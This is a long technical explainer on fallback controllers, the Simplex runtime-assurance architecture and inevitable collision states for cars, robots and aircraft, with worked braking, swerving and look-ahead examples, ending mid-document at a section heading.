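# Inevitable collision states and systems with no always-safe fallback

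## Fallbacks, and why stopping is not always one

A fallback is a prepared way of acting that a machine switches to when its normal controller can no longer be trusted. For example, a car brakes to a standstill, a drone lands, and a fighter aircraft rolls its wings level and climbs. Engineers base safety guarantees on fallbacks because they are simple, and it is far easier to prove that a braking routine works than that a neural network drives well. Much of the safety case for robots, driverless cars and aircraft rests on the argument that, whatever the complicated part of the system does, the simple part can take over in time and bring the machine to a state where nothing bad happens. This argument is valid, but it depends on conditions that ordinary operation can break.

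Several fields developed the idea independently and gave it different names. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists backup, recovery, safety and reversionary controllers, all names for roughly the same component. Control theorists often use the term "safety filter", and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) often use "shield".

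### A car, a wall and some terms

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its *state* is the set of numbers that determine what can happen next, here its distance to the wall and its speed. Its *control* is what the controller chooses from moment to moment, here an acceleration within the limits of the engine and brakes. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that follows from a starting state and a series of controls. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the rule linking states and controls as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where the state at the next time step, $x_{k+1}$, depends on the present state $x_k$, the control $u_k$ and a disturbance $w_k$, such as a gust of wind.

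Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road. A car with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ and a time of $v/a$ to stop. At 50 km/h the distance is 12 metres. At 100 km/h it is 48 metres, and stopping takes three and a half seconds. So a car doing 100 km/h at 40 metres from the wall can no longer avoid hitting it by braking.

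The absence of a collision now is therefore weak evidence of safety. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. The safe set contains only the states in the constraint set from which a given controller can keep obeying the rules forever. In their aviation example, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. At just over 30 metres he obeys the rule, but if he is closing too fast, no turn, climb or descent will stop him from breaking it.

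A safety check therefore has to look ahead, and the *look-ahead horizon* is how far into the future it examines trajectories. If the horizon is too short, the check gives no warning until it is too late to stop. At 100 km/h, a monitor that projects the car's present motion 1.5 seconds ahead detects the wall only when it is 42 metres away, but the car needs 48 metres to brake. For fallbacks that brake, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives the rule that the horizon must exceed the stopping time under maximum braking, so that the simulated vehicle has stopped when the simulation ends.

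### The Simplex arrangement

The standard way to use a fallback is the Simplex architecture, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to safely change a control system's software while the system is running.

Sha (2008), one of Simplex's developers, explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The system has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proved correct. It runs the fast program against a timer, allows it only to reorder the items, and checks whether the output is in order. If the output is late or out of order, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program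 does. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Fallbacks are harder to provide for physical machines, because a car keeps moving while its software runs, whereas an unsorted list is still intact when the timer runs out. A program also cannot always check whether a steering command is correct, as it can check whether a list is in order. Sha would instead allow a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller could still handle the state it leads to. He cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can stabilise.

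A Simplex system thus has an untrusted controller that does the useful work, a verified fallback, and a monitor (most papers call it the decision module) that chooses between them. Hobbs and colleagues set out a version that simulates the fallback afresh in every control cycle, which lasts a tenth of a second in their example of a vehicle and an obstacle:

1. The untrusted controller outputs a command.
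2. The monitor computes the state that the machine would reach by the next cycle under that command.
3. Starting from that state, the monitor simulates the fallback through to its end.
4. If the whole simulated trajectory is free of collisions and ends in a state that the designers have proved safe, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback acts.

Most of the protection comes from the third step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking only the next state would be too late, because physical systems have inertia. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and its controller commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. The monitor refuses once the wall is nearer than about 52 metres, because a tenth of a second of acceleration followed by full braking would need that much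 road. The brakes then come on with some 4 metres to spare. If the model is right, they are sure to stop the car in time, because the monitor allowed the previous command only after checking that braking would still work after it.

Mehmood and colleagues go further and do not require the fallback controller to be verified in advance. Their monitor stores the latest command sequence that passed the check. If the fallback controller then produces an unsafe plan, or none in time, the machine follows the stored sequence. In one of their simulations, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew without the monitor, but with it all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

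The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Hobbs and colleagues class as a Simplex design, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system needs a rule for handing control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control once the machine is safe and stable.

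All this assumes that the trusted parts keep running. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the monitor execute correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one voids it.

### Where the check may end

Safety has to hold for all future time, which no computer can simulate. A monitor can instead check that the fallback leads without a collision to an *invariant set*, a set of states that a system can stay inside forever under a suitable controller. For example, a car standing still among fixed obstacles with its brakes on stays in the same state, so the monitor only has to simulate the fallback until the car stops. From 100 km/h, that means simulating three and a half seconds. In symbols, let $A$ be the set of states without a collision, $B$ a set inside $A$ that the machine never leaves under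 the fallback, and $x(t)$ the trajectory that the fallback produces. If $x(t)$ lies in $A$ for every $t$ from 0 to $T$, and $x(T)$ lies in $B$, then $x(t)$ lies in $A$ forever. Schoellig and colleagues note that $B$ can be small and simple, because the monitor checks the trajectory leading into it separately. Where stopping is impossible or impractical, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

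### Three conditions on a fallback

This reasoning holds only if the machine can still reach the fallback's end state, that state is harmless, and the machine can stay in it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

A car can be too close to a wall to reach its fallback of stopping safely. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) describes a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h only 2 metres from a large wall. With the brakes assumed above, a car can stop within 2 metres only from about 20 km/h or less. The proof that the fallback is safe still holds, but it doesn't help a car that can't reach the fallback. If the wall is too wide to steer round, the car is in an inevitable collision state, one from which every possible future trajectory ends in a collision. LaValle adds that a robot moving in a plane can swerve to avoid small obstacles, so a car that cannot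 stop before a post may still get round it. A monitor that simulates only braking would treat that state as lost. In principle, a Simplex car that starts out safe can always reach its fallback. In practice, its model may assume dry asphalt where there is ice, or its sensors may detect the wall late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the real system departs from it significantly.

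A car that stops on a railway crossing has carried out its fallback perfectly and can stay there for hours, but it could still be hit by a train. The proof treated a standstill as harmless by assuming that obstacles outside the car were fixed. More generally, *Policy Library CBF* (2026) observes that a robot that knows only what its sensors currently show usually cannot certify safety for all time without strong assumptions about its future surroundings. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable, stopped condition that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip, and the term correctly implies that some risk can remain.

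A case similar to the crossing example happened in Phoenix on 7 January 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* records that a Waymo robotaxi reportedly entered light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) describes a resident's video in which trains approach from both directions and the empty car reverses down the line. No collision or injury was reported. The passenger evidently did not think the stopped car was safe, but the case is poor evidence about the fallback software because neither account establishes why the car stopped.

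Two months later, on 7 March, another Waymo car stopped at a railway crossing just short of the tracks, as BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports. According to the company's account in Newswav's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm*, the car was "acting conservatively" after the warning lights came on, and made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres before the tracks. That may well have been far enough, but Waymo acknowledged the concern caused by stopping past the crossing gate. The rule "when in doubt, stop" does not specify where to stop.

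For a fast-moving swarm of fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest a fallback in which all the aircraft fly in circles that do not intersect, to give humans time to intervene. In theory, a steady turn meets their definition of a permanently safe command sequence, in which the machine repeats its last command forever. But this fallback is not sustainable, because the aircraft eventually run out of fuel.

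The error is to leave fuel out of the state. An aeroplane in a holding circle returns to the same position, speed and heading after every lap, but with less fuel. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel as a state variable in an example with two spacecraft, and require that it never fall below zero. The thrusters are off on the orbits they choose as a fallback, so the fuel stays constant and the set is invariant in their model. The aeroplane's circle is guaranteed safe only within its *endurance*, the time for which a system can keep up its present activity before its fuel or energy runs out, so somebody has to plan what the aeroplane will do after circling.

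The later sections take these conditions in order. Those on reachability cover how to test whether a collision is already unavoidable, how far ahead to look, what to assume about others, which guarantee a designer can keep, and how to run the check on a moving robot. The discussion of harmlessness covers when and where road vehicles should stop. Aircraft and walking robots cannot simply freeze, and fuel, batteries and orbital drift limit how long they and other machines can do anything else. One manoeuvre rarely meets all three conditions everywhere, so designers combine several fallbacks and need to take care when switching between them. The remaining cases, in which no fallback meets the conditions, are machines that must act when nobody can rule out harm any longer, and learned controllers and software agents for which doing nothing is itself unsafe. The last section discusses what a fallback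 can guarantee.

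## Testing whether a collision is already unavoidable

A designer needs a way to test whether the fallback, or anything else the machine could try, can still prevent a collision. *Inevitable Collision States* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) introduced and formally defined the term "inevitable collision state" (ICS). A longer version in 2004 applied the idea to a robot that cannot see all of its surroundings.

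### The definition

Let $s$ be the machine's present state, and let $\phi$ be a *control input*, a complete schedule of what the steering, engine and brakes will do from now on. $\Phi$ is the set of all control inputs that the machine can physically carry out, and $\phi(s,t)$ is the state that it reaches at time $t$ if it starts in $s$ and follows $\phi$. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, writes the definition like this:

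$$s \text{ is an ICS} \iff \forall \phi \in \Phi,\ \exists t:\ \phi(s,t) \text{ is a collision state at time } t$$

In words, every control input eventually leads to a collision, though the time and the obstacle can differ between inputs. The machine may crash after one second if it brakes and after a minute if it turns. The definition includes "at time $t$" because a place that is empty now may have a lorry in it three seconds later. Applying the definition therefore requires some account of how every obstacle will move, and the next section discusses what to assume when nobody knows.

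Restricting the control inputs to $\Phi$ keeps the definition realistic. In Fraichard's example, a robot travelling at 50 mph could avoid many collisions by stopping instantly, but no vehicle can do that, so $\Phi$ excludes it.

A state that is not an ICS has at least one trajectory that stays free of collisions forever. Every later state on that trajectory is also not an ICS, because the machine can follow the rest of it. A machine that starts outside the ICS can therefore always stay outside, as long as its information about the obstacles is right. Once inside, it can only pass from one ICS to another until it crashes. If a guarantee has no time limit, the recoverable states are exactly those outside the ICS. A closely related concept in viability theory, a branch of mathematics, is the viability kernel, the set of all states from which a system can obey its constraints forever. *Safe Motion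 using Viability Kernels* adapts an algorithm that approximates this kernel for use with robots.

Only collisions count in the definition, so a machine can be stuck without being in an ICS. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot back out. The car is not in an ICS, because it can stop before the end wall and stay there. A small aeroplane in a cave full of winding corridors cannot stop. If no route through the corridors avoids the walls, every state in the cave is an ICS, and so is every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid entering the cave.

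The idea of an inevitable collision state is older than the term, and later roboticists trace it to the "obstacle shadow" of two computer scientists, John Reif and Micha Sharir. Their *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, first published in 1985, studies how hard it is to plan a path among obstacles whose motion is known in advance. The body being steered has a top speed but no momentum, so it can turn or stop instantly, though a faster obstacle can still catch it. Reif and Sharir proved that the problem in three dimensions is PSPACE-hard if the obstacles can rotate, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for such problems. The proof relies on an arrangement of spinning discs that cars will not encounter. For a fixed number of convex obstacles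 moving across a plane in straight lines without rotating, they found a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the obstacles' complexity.

Another forerunner is the "region of inevitable collision", a term that *Approximating State-Space Obstacles for Non-Holonomic Motion Planning* credits to LaValle and Kuffner. In this region, the machine's own momentum makes a collision unavoidable. If a machine had no momentum and the obstacles were fixed, a collision would be unavoidable only where the machine was already touching an obstacle.

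### Intersections and unions

The definition can't be checked directly, because a machine usually has infinitely many control inputs. Three properties make it usable, and Parthasarathi (2006), in *Characterization of the Inevitable Collision States for a Car-Like vehicle*, a thesis that Fraichard supervised, proves each of them in a few lines. Let $B(t)$ be the set of states in which the machine touches obstacle $B$ at time $t$. For a single control input $\phi$, the states that lead to a collision with $B$ are

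$$ICO(B,\phi) = \{s : \exists t,\ \phi(s,t) \in B(t)\}$$

where ICO stands for "inevitable collision obstacle". $ICO(B)$, without the $\phi$, is the set of states from which every control input leads to a collision with $B$.

The first property follows immediately. A state belongs to $ICO(B)$ exactly when it belongs to $ICO(B,\phi)$ for every $\phi$, so $ICO(B)$ is the intersection of all these sets:

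$$ICO(B) = \bigcap_{\phi \in \Phi} ICO(B,\phi)$$

Now suppose there are several obstacles, $B_1$, $B_2$ and so on, and fix one control input. The machine then has only one future trajectory, and this trajectory ends in a collision if it hits at least one of the obstacles. So for a fixed control input the obstacles combine by union. Putting the two rules together gives a formula for the whole scene:

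$$ICO\Big(\bigcup_i B_i\Big) = \bigcap_{\phi \in \Phi}\ \bigcup_i\ ICO(B_i,\phi)$$

For each control input, the formula collects the states from which that input leads to a collision with at least one obstacle. The inevitable collision states are those that appear in every collection.

The third property allows a computer to do this for a short list of manoeuvres instead of all of $\Phi$. Let $I$ be a subset of $\Phi$, for instance full braking with the wheels straight, turned fully left and turned fully right. Leaving sets out of an intersection can only make the result larger or leave it unchanged, so

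$$ICO(B) \subseteq \bigcap_{\phi \in I} ICO(B,\phi)$$

A test of these three manoeuvres therefore flags every ICS, because every manoeuvre fails from such a state, including these three. It may also flag some recoverable states, from which only an untested manoeuvre would have worked. If a state passes, the test has found a manoeuvre that avoids the collision, and the machine can use it as its fallback. Erring towards false alarms is right for a safety check, because a false alarm only restricts the machine's movement somewhat, while a missed ICS could lead to a crash.

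The argument doesn't extend to other shortcuts. Leaving out an obstacle makes the unions smaller, so lost states can pass the test. Stopping the simulation of a manoeuvre too early has the same effect, which is why the look-ahead horizon needs its own section. Every tested manoeuvre must also belong to $\Phi$. For example, braking computed for dry asphalt does not belong to $\Phi$ on ice.

### Braking and reversing

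Suppose a robot vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall that is too wide to steer round, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 2.9 seconds and $v^2/2a = 400/14 \approx 28.6$ metres to stop. If the wall is nearer than that, the robot is in an ICS.

The result changes if the obstacle is moving towards the robot. Fraichard considers a robot confined to a line, with an object approaching at a constant speed $v_b$, and derives the distance

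$$d(v, v_b) = \frac{(v + v_b)^2}{2a}$$

For an object approaching at 10 metres per second, this is $900/14$, or 64.3 metres. A robot driving towards a wall at 30 metres per second needs the same distance to stop, because in both cases the gap is closing at 30 metres per second and the robot has to bring this closing speed to zero before the gap is gone.

It cannot do that by stopping. Starting from 64.3 metres, the robot travels 28.6 metres in the 2.9 seconds it takes to stop. The object also covers 28.6 metres in that time, leaving a gap of 7.1 metres. If the robot stays there, the object hits it 0.7 seconds later. To avoid this, the robot has to accelerate backwards at 7 metres per second squared until it matches the object's speed of 10 metres per second, which it does just as the gap reaches zero. It then has to keep reversing for as long as the object keeps coming. Few real vehicles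 can accelerate in reverse as hard as they brake. If the robot can only manage 3 metres per second squared in reverse, the required distance rises to 73.8 metres. If it has no reverse gear and cannot leave the line, it is in an ICS at any distance.

With the approaching object 40 metres away, the robot would pass a check that treats everything as stationary, because it can stop within 28.6 metres, although a collision is already certain. The Dynamic Window approach, a popular way of steering robots, uses this kind of check. It allows a speed if the robot could stop before hitting an object, assuming the object stays put. According to Fraichard, the museum guide robots Rhino, Minerva and Robox used it and worked in crowds for long periods without any noticeable collision problems. He conjectures that this was only because visitors got out of the way, and suggests that the robots could have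 hit people in a crowd of blind visitors. He offers no experiment to support this, but it's hard to see what else would have prevented a collision with someone walking steadily towards a robot.

### Swerving

If the obstacle were a post instead of a wall, the robot could avoid it by moving, say, 2 metres to the side. With a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this takes $\sqrt{2 \times 2/5}$, or about 0.9 seconds. At a constant forward speed of 20 metres per second, the robot travels about 18 metres in that time. A braking-only test is therefore wrong whenever the post is between 18 and 28.6 metres away.

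The error of a braking-only test grows with speed, because stopping distance increases with the square of the speed and swerving distance only in proportion to it. With these figures the two distances are equal at about 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h). At 10 metres per second braking is better, needing 7.1 metres against 8.9 for swerving. At 30 metres per second the robot needs 64.3 metres to stop but only 26.8 to swerve, so the test would rule out more than 37 metres of usable road.

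However, a state is recoverable only if the trajectory also stays free of collisions after the robot passes the post. When the robot has moved 2 metres sideways, it is still sliding across the road at 4.5 metres per second. Straightening out takes another 0.9 seconds and 2 metres of width. If a barrier on that side limits the robot to 2 metres in total, the robot has to start straightening after the first metre. The manoeuvre then takes 1.3 seconds and 25 metres of road. Swerving still needs less distance than braking, but the difference is 3 metres instead of 10.

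### Proving that there is no escape

For some purposes, the safe direction of error is reversed. Suppose an emergency system should take control from a human driver only when the driver can no longer avoid a collision. If it checks a hundred manoeuvres and all of them fail, another could still work, in which case taking control would be unnecessary. *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* objects to methods that search for an evasive manoeuvre because failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

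One way to get such a proof is to assume the vehicle can do more than it really can. In the example with the post, suppose an imaginary robot can brake at the full 7 metres per second squared and swerve at the full 5 at the same time. Real tyres usually can't do this, because braking and steering share the same grip. The imaginary robot still needs 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres sideways, and even under full braking it travels 15.1 metres forward in that time. If the post is nearer than 15.1 metres, the imaginary robot hits it, so the real one must too.

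At 20 metres per second, the two methods together decide most cases. Beyond 17.9 metres the robot can escape, provided the road beside the post is clear, and below 15.1 metres it cannot. Neither method decides the cases in the 2.8 metres between. Testing more manoeuvres with a better tyre model would narrow this gap.

Engineers can do the same for a whole set of states with *reachability analysis*, which computes every state a machine could reach rather than trying control inputs one by one. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) uses it to avoid the limits of testing only a sample of inputs, and gives an example algorithm for fixed obstacles. *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories* notes that the exact set is hard to compute quickly, even for a bicycle model (a simplified car with one front and one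 rear wheel) among a moderately complex set of fixed obstacles.

### Why obstacles cannot be checked one at a time

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second along a single lane with barriers on both sides. A lorry has stopped 50 metres ahead. Another lorry is 20 metres behind, travelling at 30 metres per second, and its driver will not brake. The car can brake at 7 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3. The table gives the result of three manoeuvres against each lorry, ignoring the other lorry and the car's length.

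| Manoeuvre | Stopped lorry, 50 m ahead | Fast lorry, 20 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fully | No collision: the car stops after 28.6 m | Collision after 1.4 s |
| Hold 20 m/s | Collision after 2.5 s | Collision after 2.0 s |
| Accelerate to 30 m/s | Collision after 2.2 s | No collision: the gap never falls below 3.3 m |

Every row of the table contains a collision, so none of the manoeuvres avoids both lorries. A program that checks each lorry separately misses this and reports that the car is safe both times, because each column contains a manoeuvre that avoids that one lorry.

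The collision here is unavoidable, although a test of only three manoeuvres can give a false alarm. Whatever the car does, it stays in the gap between the two lorries, and the gap closes after 70/30, or 2.3 seconds. Even a car that could change its speed instantly would collide. Reif and Sharir use the same kind of reasoning in their method for a body that can move only along a line. They track the stretches of the line that the body could have reached without a collision, and update them as the obstacles move. If no stretch is left, the body cannot avoid a collision.

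The formula for several obstacles has the union inside the intersection for this reason. Checking the obstacles separately amounts to doing the two operations in the opposite order:

$$\bigcup_i\ \bigcap_{\phi \in \Phi} ICO(B_i,\phi)\ \subseteq\ \bigcap_{\phi \in \Phi}\ \bigcup_i\ ICO(B_i,\phi)$$

The set on the left contains the states from which a collision with one particular obstacle is unavoidable. The set on the right also contains states like the car's, where some control inputs lead into one obstacle and all the others into another. A program that computes the left-hand set will wrongly classify these states as safe.

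Testing correctly for inevitable collision states (ICS) takes extra computation. In *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) point out that the ICS normally have to be recomputed from scratch whenever another object appears. They propose a modified calculation that can add obstacles one after another.

### Too few manoeuvres among many obstacles

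If an empty lane replaces the barrier beside the car, a swerve adds a fourth row to the table, with no collision in either column, so the state is recoverable. A test that tried only the original three manoeuvres would still flag it as an inevitable collision state. Parthasarathi found regions of such states in his study of a car-like vehicle with two moving obstacles. In one region, some of the tested manoeuvres hit the first obstacle and the rest hit the second. He shows that testing more manoeuvres can make such a region disappear. Regions where every manoeuvre hits the same obstacle can shrink as he adds manoeuvres, but they don't disappear.

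He measures a test's quality by dividing the volume of the true ICS by the volume of the states the test flags, so a perfect test scores 1. He argues that for a fixed list of manoeuvres, the quality falls as the number of obstacles grows. If only one manoeuvre on the list avoids a collision, a new obstacle in its path makes the test flag the state, even though a manoeuvre that isn't on the list might still be safe. A test that works with a given list on an empty motorway may therefore flag nearly every state in a crowded street.

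Many of the test's false alarms come from manoeuvres that start far from the obstacle and end in a collision. Suppose a robot holds its speed and heading on a course that crosses the path of a moving object a minute from now. If both would reach the crossing point at the same time, the test already counts that manoeuvre as a collision, even though the two are a kilometre apart. For each manoeuvre, the states that lead to a collision form a strip that extends endlessly away from the obstacle. Where the strips of different manoeuvres overlap, the test flags states that are far from any danger.

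Parthasarathi's remedy is the *imitating manoeuvre*, in which the robot matches the obstacle's speed and direction as quickly as it can and then copies its movements. The distance between them stays the same once their motion matches, so a collision can only happen before then. The manoeuvre therefore fails only from states close to the obstacle, and the faster the robot can match the obstacle's motion, the fewer of these there are. Braking before a wall is a special case in which the obstacle's speed is zero. Reversing away from the approaching object and accelerating to 30 metres per second in front of the fast lorry are also special cases. On a straight line, the distance needed is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the available acceleration. For the fast lorry, this is 100/6, or 16.7 metres, so the car's 20 metres would have been enough if the road ahead had been clear.

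The method works only if the robot can move as the obstacle does. A car cannot copy a faster motorcycle or a pedestrian who steps sideways. The method also handles only one obstacle at a time. The car between the lorries can imitate the stopped one by braking or the fast one by accelerating, but either way it hits the other lorry.

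## Deciding how far ahead to look and what to assume about others

A test for inevitable collision states (ICS) needs a prediction of how everything else will move, and a computer running the test needs a time to stop simulating, but the definition specifies neither. In 2007 Fraichard addressed both in three criteria for any robot that decides its own motion. The robot should consider its own dynamics (how hard it can brake, accelerate and turn), consider how the objects around it will move, and reason over an infinite look-ahead horizon.

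A monitor with a finite horizon can miss a collision that is already inevitable. The robot vehicle in the earlier example, confined to a line, needs 64.3 metres to brake from 20 metres per second and reverse away from an object approaching at 10. If the object is only 60 metres away, a collision is certain. But a monitor that simulates full braking for 2.9 seconds, the robot's entire stopping time, detects no collision, because when the simulation ends the robot is standing still and the object is still 2.9 metres away. The object hits the robot 0.3 seconds later, even if the robot reverses as hard as it can.

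A horizon of 4 seconds is long enough for this case, but other cases need a much longer one. If the robot can reverse at only 9 metres per second, the object gains a metre on it every second. With a gap of 300 metres, the collision is five minutes away but just as certain. Fraichard concludes that a collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future, so no fixed horizon is long enough in every case.

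He doesn't apply all three criteria to every machine. A slow robot can ignore its own dynamics. If nothing else moves, the robot has no other motion to predict, and its stopping time is a long enough horizon. The horizon may also end when the robot reaches its goal, provided the goal is a safe place to be.

### Robots that broke the criteria and did not crash

Fraichard compared the criteria with methods that had already steered robots among the public. The tour guide Rackham, at the Space-City museum in Toulouse, used the Nearness Diagram, which sorts the directions around the robot into free and blocked and picks a free one. The Nearness Diagram and the Dynamic Window both treat a walking visitor as a fixed object, although the Dynamic Window accounts for the robot's braking.

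The Velocity Obstacle method comes closest to meeting the criteria. It steered an automated wheelchair called MAid through the concourse of the central station in Ulm. The method assumes that each object will keep its present speed and direction, and calculates the cone of wheelchair velocities that would lead to a collision with that object. The wheelchair should choose a velocity outside every cone. In practice, the method also permits velocities that lead to a collision only after some chosen time, which violates the requirement for an infinite horizon. The method in *Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments using Acceleration Obstacles* (Stern and Shiller, 2025) rules out accelerations instead of velocities, which suits a robot that cannot change its speed instantly. It can handle obstacles on curved paths, but it needs those paths as an input.

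Fraichard conjectures that people did all the avoiding around the wheelchair as well as the tour guides. He also describes driverless forklifts and container carriers, which stop for anything unexpected on their route but don't account for its motion. He writes that collisions do happen with these vehicles. The contrast fits his conjecture, but he gives no collision figures for either group. Even so, a lack of collisions in a crowd is weak evidence for a navigation method if people in the crowd helped avoid them.

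### The compactor

The necessary horizon can be calculated exactly in a simple case. In *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, Fraichard (2014) puts a robot inside a car crusher, between a fixed plate and one that moves towards it at constant speed until they meet. Until the robot leaves the gap between the plates, it can move only left or right.

Suppose the moving plate is 30 metres away and approaches at 3 metres per second. The time to the collision, $t_c$, is then 10 seconds. The nearer exit is 8 metres to the left and the robot can do 2 metres per second, so its escape time, $\delta_e$, is 4 seconds. If the robot stands still, it is in an ICS from the sixth second on, because after that it can no longer get out. Fraichard derives one limit on the decision time $\delta_d$ and another on the horizon $\delta_h$:

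$$\delta_d < t_c - \delta_e \qquad\qquad \delta_h \ge \delta_d + \delta_e$$

The robot must therefore decide in less than 6 seconds. If it needs 1 second to decide, it must look at least 5 seconds ahead, because driving out takes another 4 seconds. Looking exactly 5 seconds ahead, it gets out just as the plates meet. If it looks only 4.5 seconds ahead, it has 3.5 seconds left to drive and is still a metre short of the exit when they meet.

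Looking too short a time ahead remains a problem even for a real robot, which checks its surroundings many times a second and can correct its plan. A robot that decides instantly but looks only 3.5 seconds ahead will also be a metre short, however often it checks, because it detects no danger until the critical moment. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) makes a similar point about methods that guarantee safety for a fixed period, which assume, without a guarantee, that the period is long enough to compute the next safe trajectory.

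The necessary horizon depends on the surroundings as well as on the robot. Suppose the plate is so wide that the exit is 480 metres away, and it moves at only 5 centimetres per second. The collision is then 10 minutes away, and the robot needs 4 minutes to escape, so it has to start moving while the plate is still 12 metres away. With a 10-second horizon, which was ample in the first compactor, the robot would foresee the collision only when the plate was half a metre away, and it could then cover just 20 of the 480 metres. At the other extreme, a plate that is close or fast leaves almost no time to decide. Fraichard notes that a robot may face both problems at once, having to consider events far in the future with very little time to do so.

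The horizon must also extend beyond the first escape. Fraichard adds a second plate, which follows the first and sits slightly further to the left. Suppose it arrives 3 seconds after the first and reaches 12 metres further left, and the exit on the right is too far to use. The robot then has to cover 20 metres, which takes 10 seconds, so it must set off within 3 seconds instead of 6. If it looks only 5 seconds ahead, it escapes the first plate just in time but is still 6 metres short of safety when the second arrives.

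### Predicting one future or allowing for all of them

In the compactor, the robot has an exact model of how the plates will move. Fraichard uses the term *deterministic model* for a prediction that gives each object a single future motion. Such a model is sometimes available in advance, for example in space applications. Usually the robot has to extrapolate from what an object is doing now, or use a learned model of how objects tend to move in that place.

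A guarantee based on a deterministic model holds only if the prediction comes true, and predictions get worse with time. Suppose a robot predicts that a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second will continue in a straight line, but he immediately turns round and walks back at the same speed. After one second he is 3 metres from his predicted position, and after ten seconds he is 30 metres from it. Lengthening the horizon to satisfy one criterion therefore makes another harder to satisfy.

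A *conservative model* avoids this problem by including every position an object could reach, given bounds on its motion. If only its top speed is known, these positions form a disc that grows at that speed. Van den Berg and Overmars, in *Planning the Shortest Safe Path amidst Unpredictably Moving Obstacles*, compute the shortest path that avoids many such discs, and their program takes only milliseconds. The robot cannot collide while following the path, whatever the obstacles do within their speed limits. But the discs keep growing after it arrives, so the path doesn't guarantee that the robot can stay there safely.

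A person stands in the middle of a round hall with a radius of 20 metres. The table gives the disc's radius and the share of the floor it covers, for someone who moves at up to 2 metres per second and for a sprinter who moves at up to 8.

| Look-ahead horizon | Up to 2 m/s | Up to 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 m, 1% of the floor | 8 m, 16% of the floor |
| 2.86 s | 5.7 m, 8% of the floor | 22.9 m, the whole floor |
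| 5 s | 10 m, 25% of the floor | 40 m, the whole floor |
| 10 s | 20 m, the whole floor | 80 m, the whole floor |

After 10 seconds, even the slower person could be anywhere in the hall. Every trajectory that stays in the hall then runs into the disc, so every state in the hall counts as an ICS, including that of a robot parked against the wall with its motor off. This means only that the test can't rule out the person walking into the robot, but a planner that requires proof of safety will find no permissible move. Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, concludes that nobody can guarantee *absolute motion safety* among people, meaning that no collision ever happens, whatever others do. Probabilistic models, which estimate how likely each position is, avoid this deadlock but can only reduce the risk of a collision.

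Objects that the robot cannot see make things worse. Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on the edge of the robot's field of view as an object that might start moving towards the robot. In one of their simulations, the sensors have a range of 80 metres and objects can travel at 20 metres per second, so something could reach the robot after 4 seconds even if the robot is standing still and sees nothing.

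Some assumptions about an obstacle's motion fall between a single predicted path and a growing disc. *Methods for Collision–Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (Hoy, 2018) reviews methods that keep a vehicle where an obstacle cannot easily reach it. Under certain assumptions about the obstacle's motion, such a place exists just behind the obstacle, and a robot that stays there is safe over an infinite horizon. This guarantee depends on the assumptions being true, which is less likely for a pedestrian, who can turn round on the spot, than for a lorry.

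### When a finite horizon is enough

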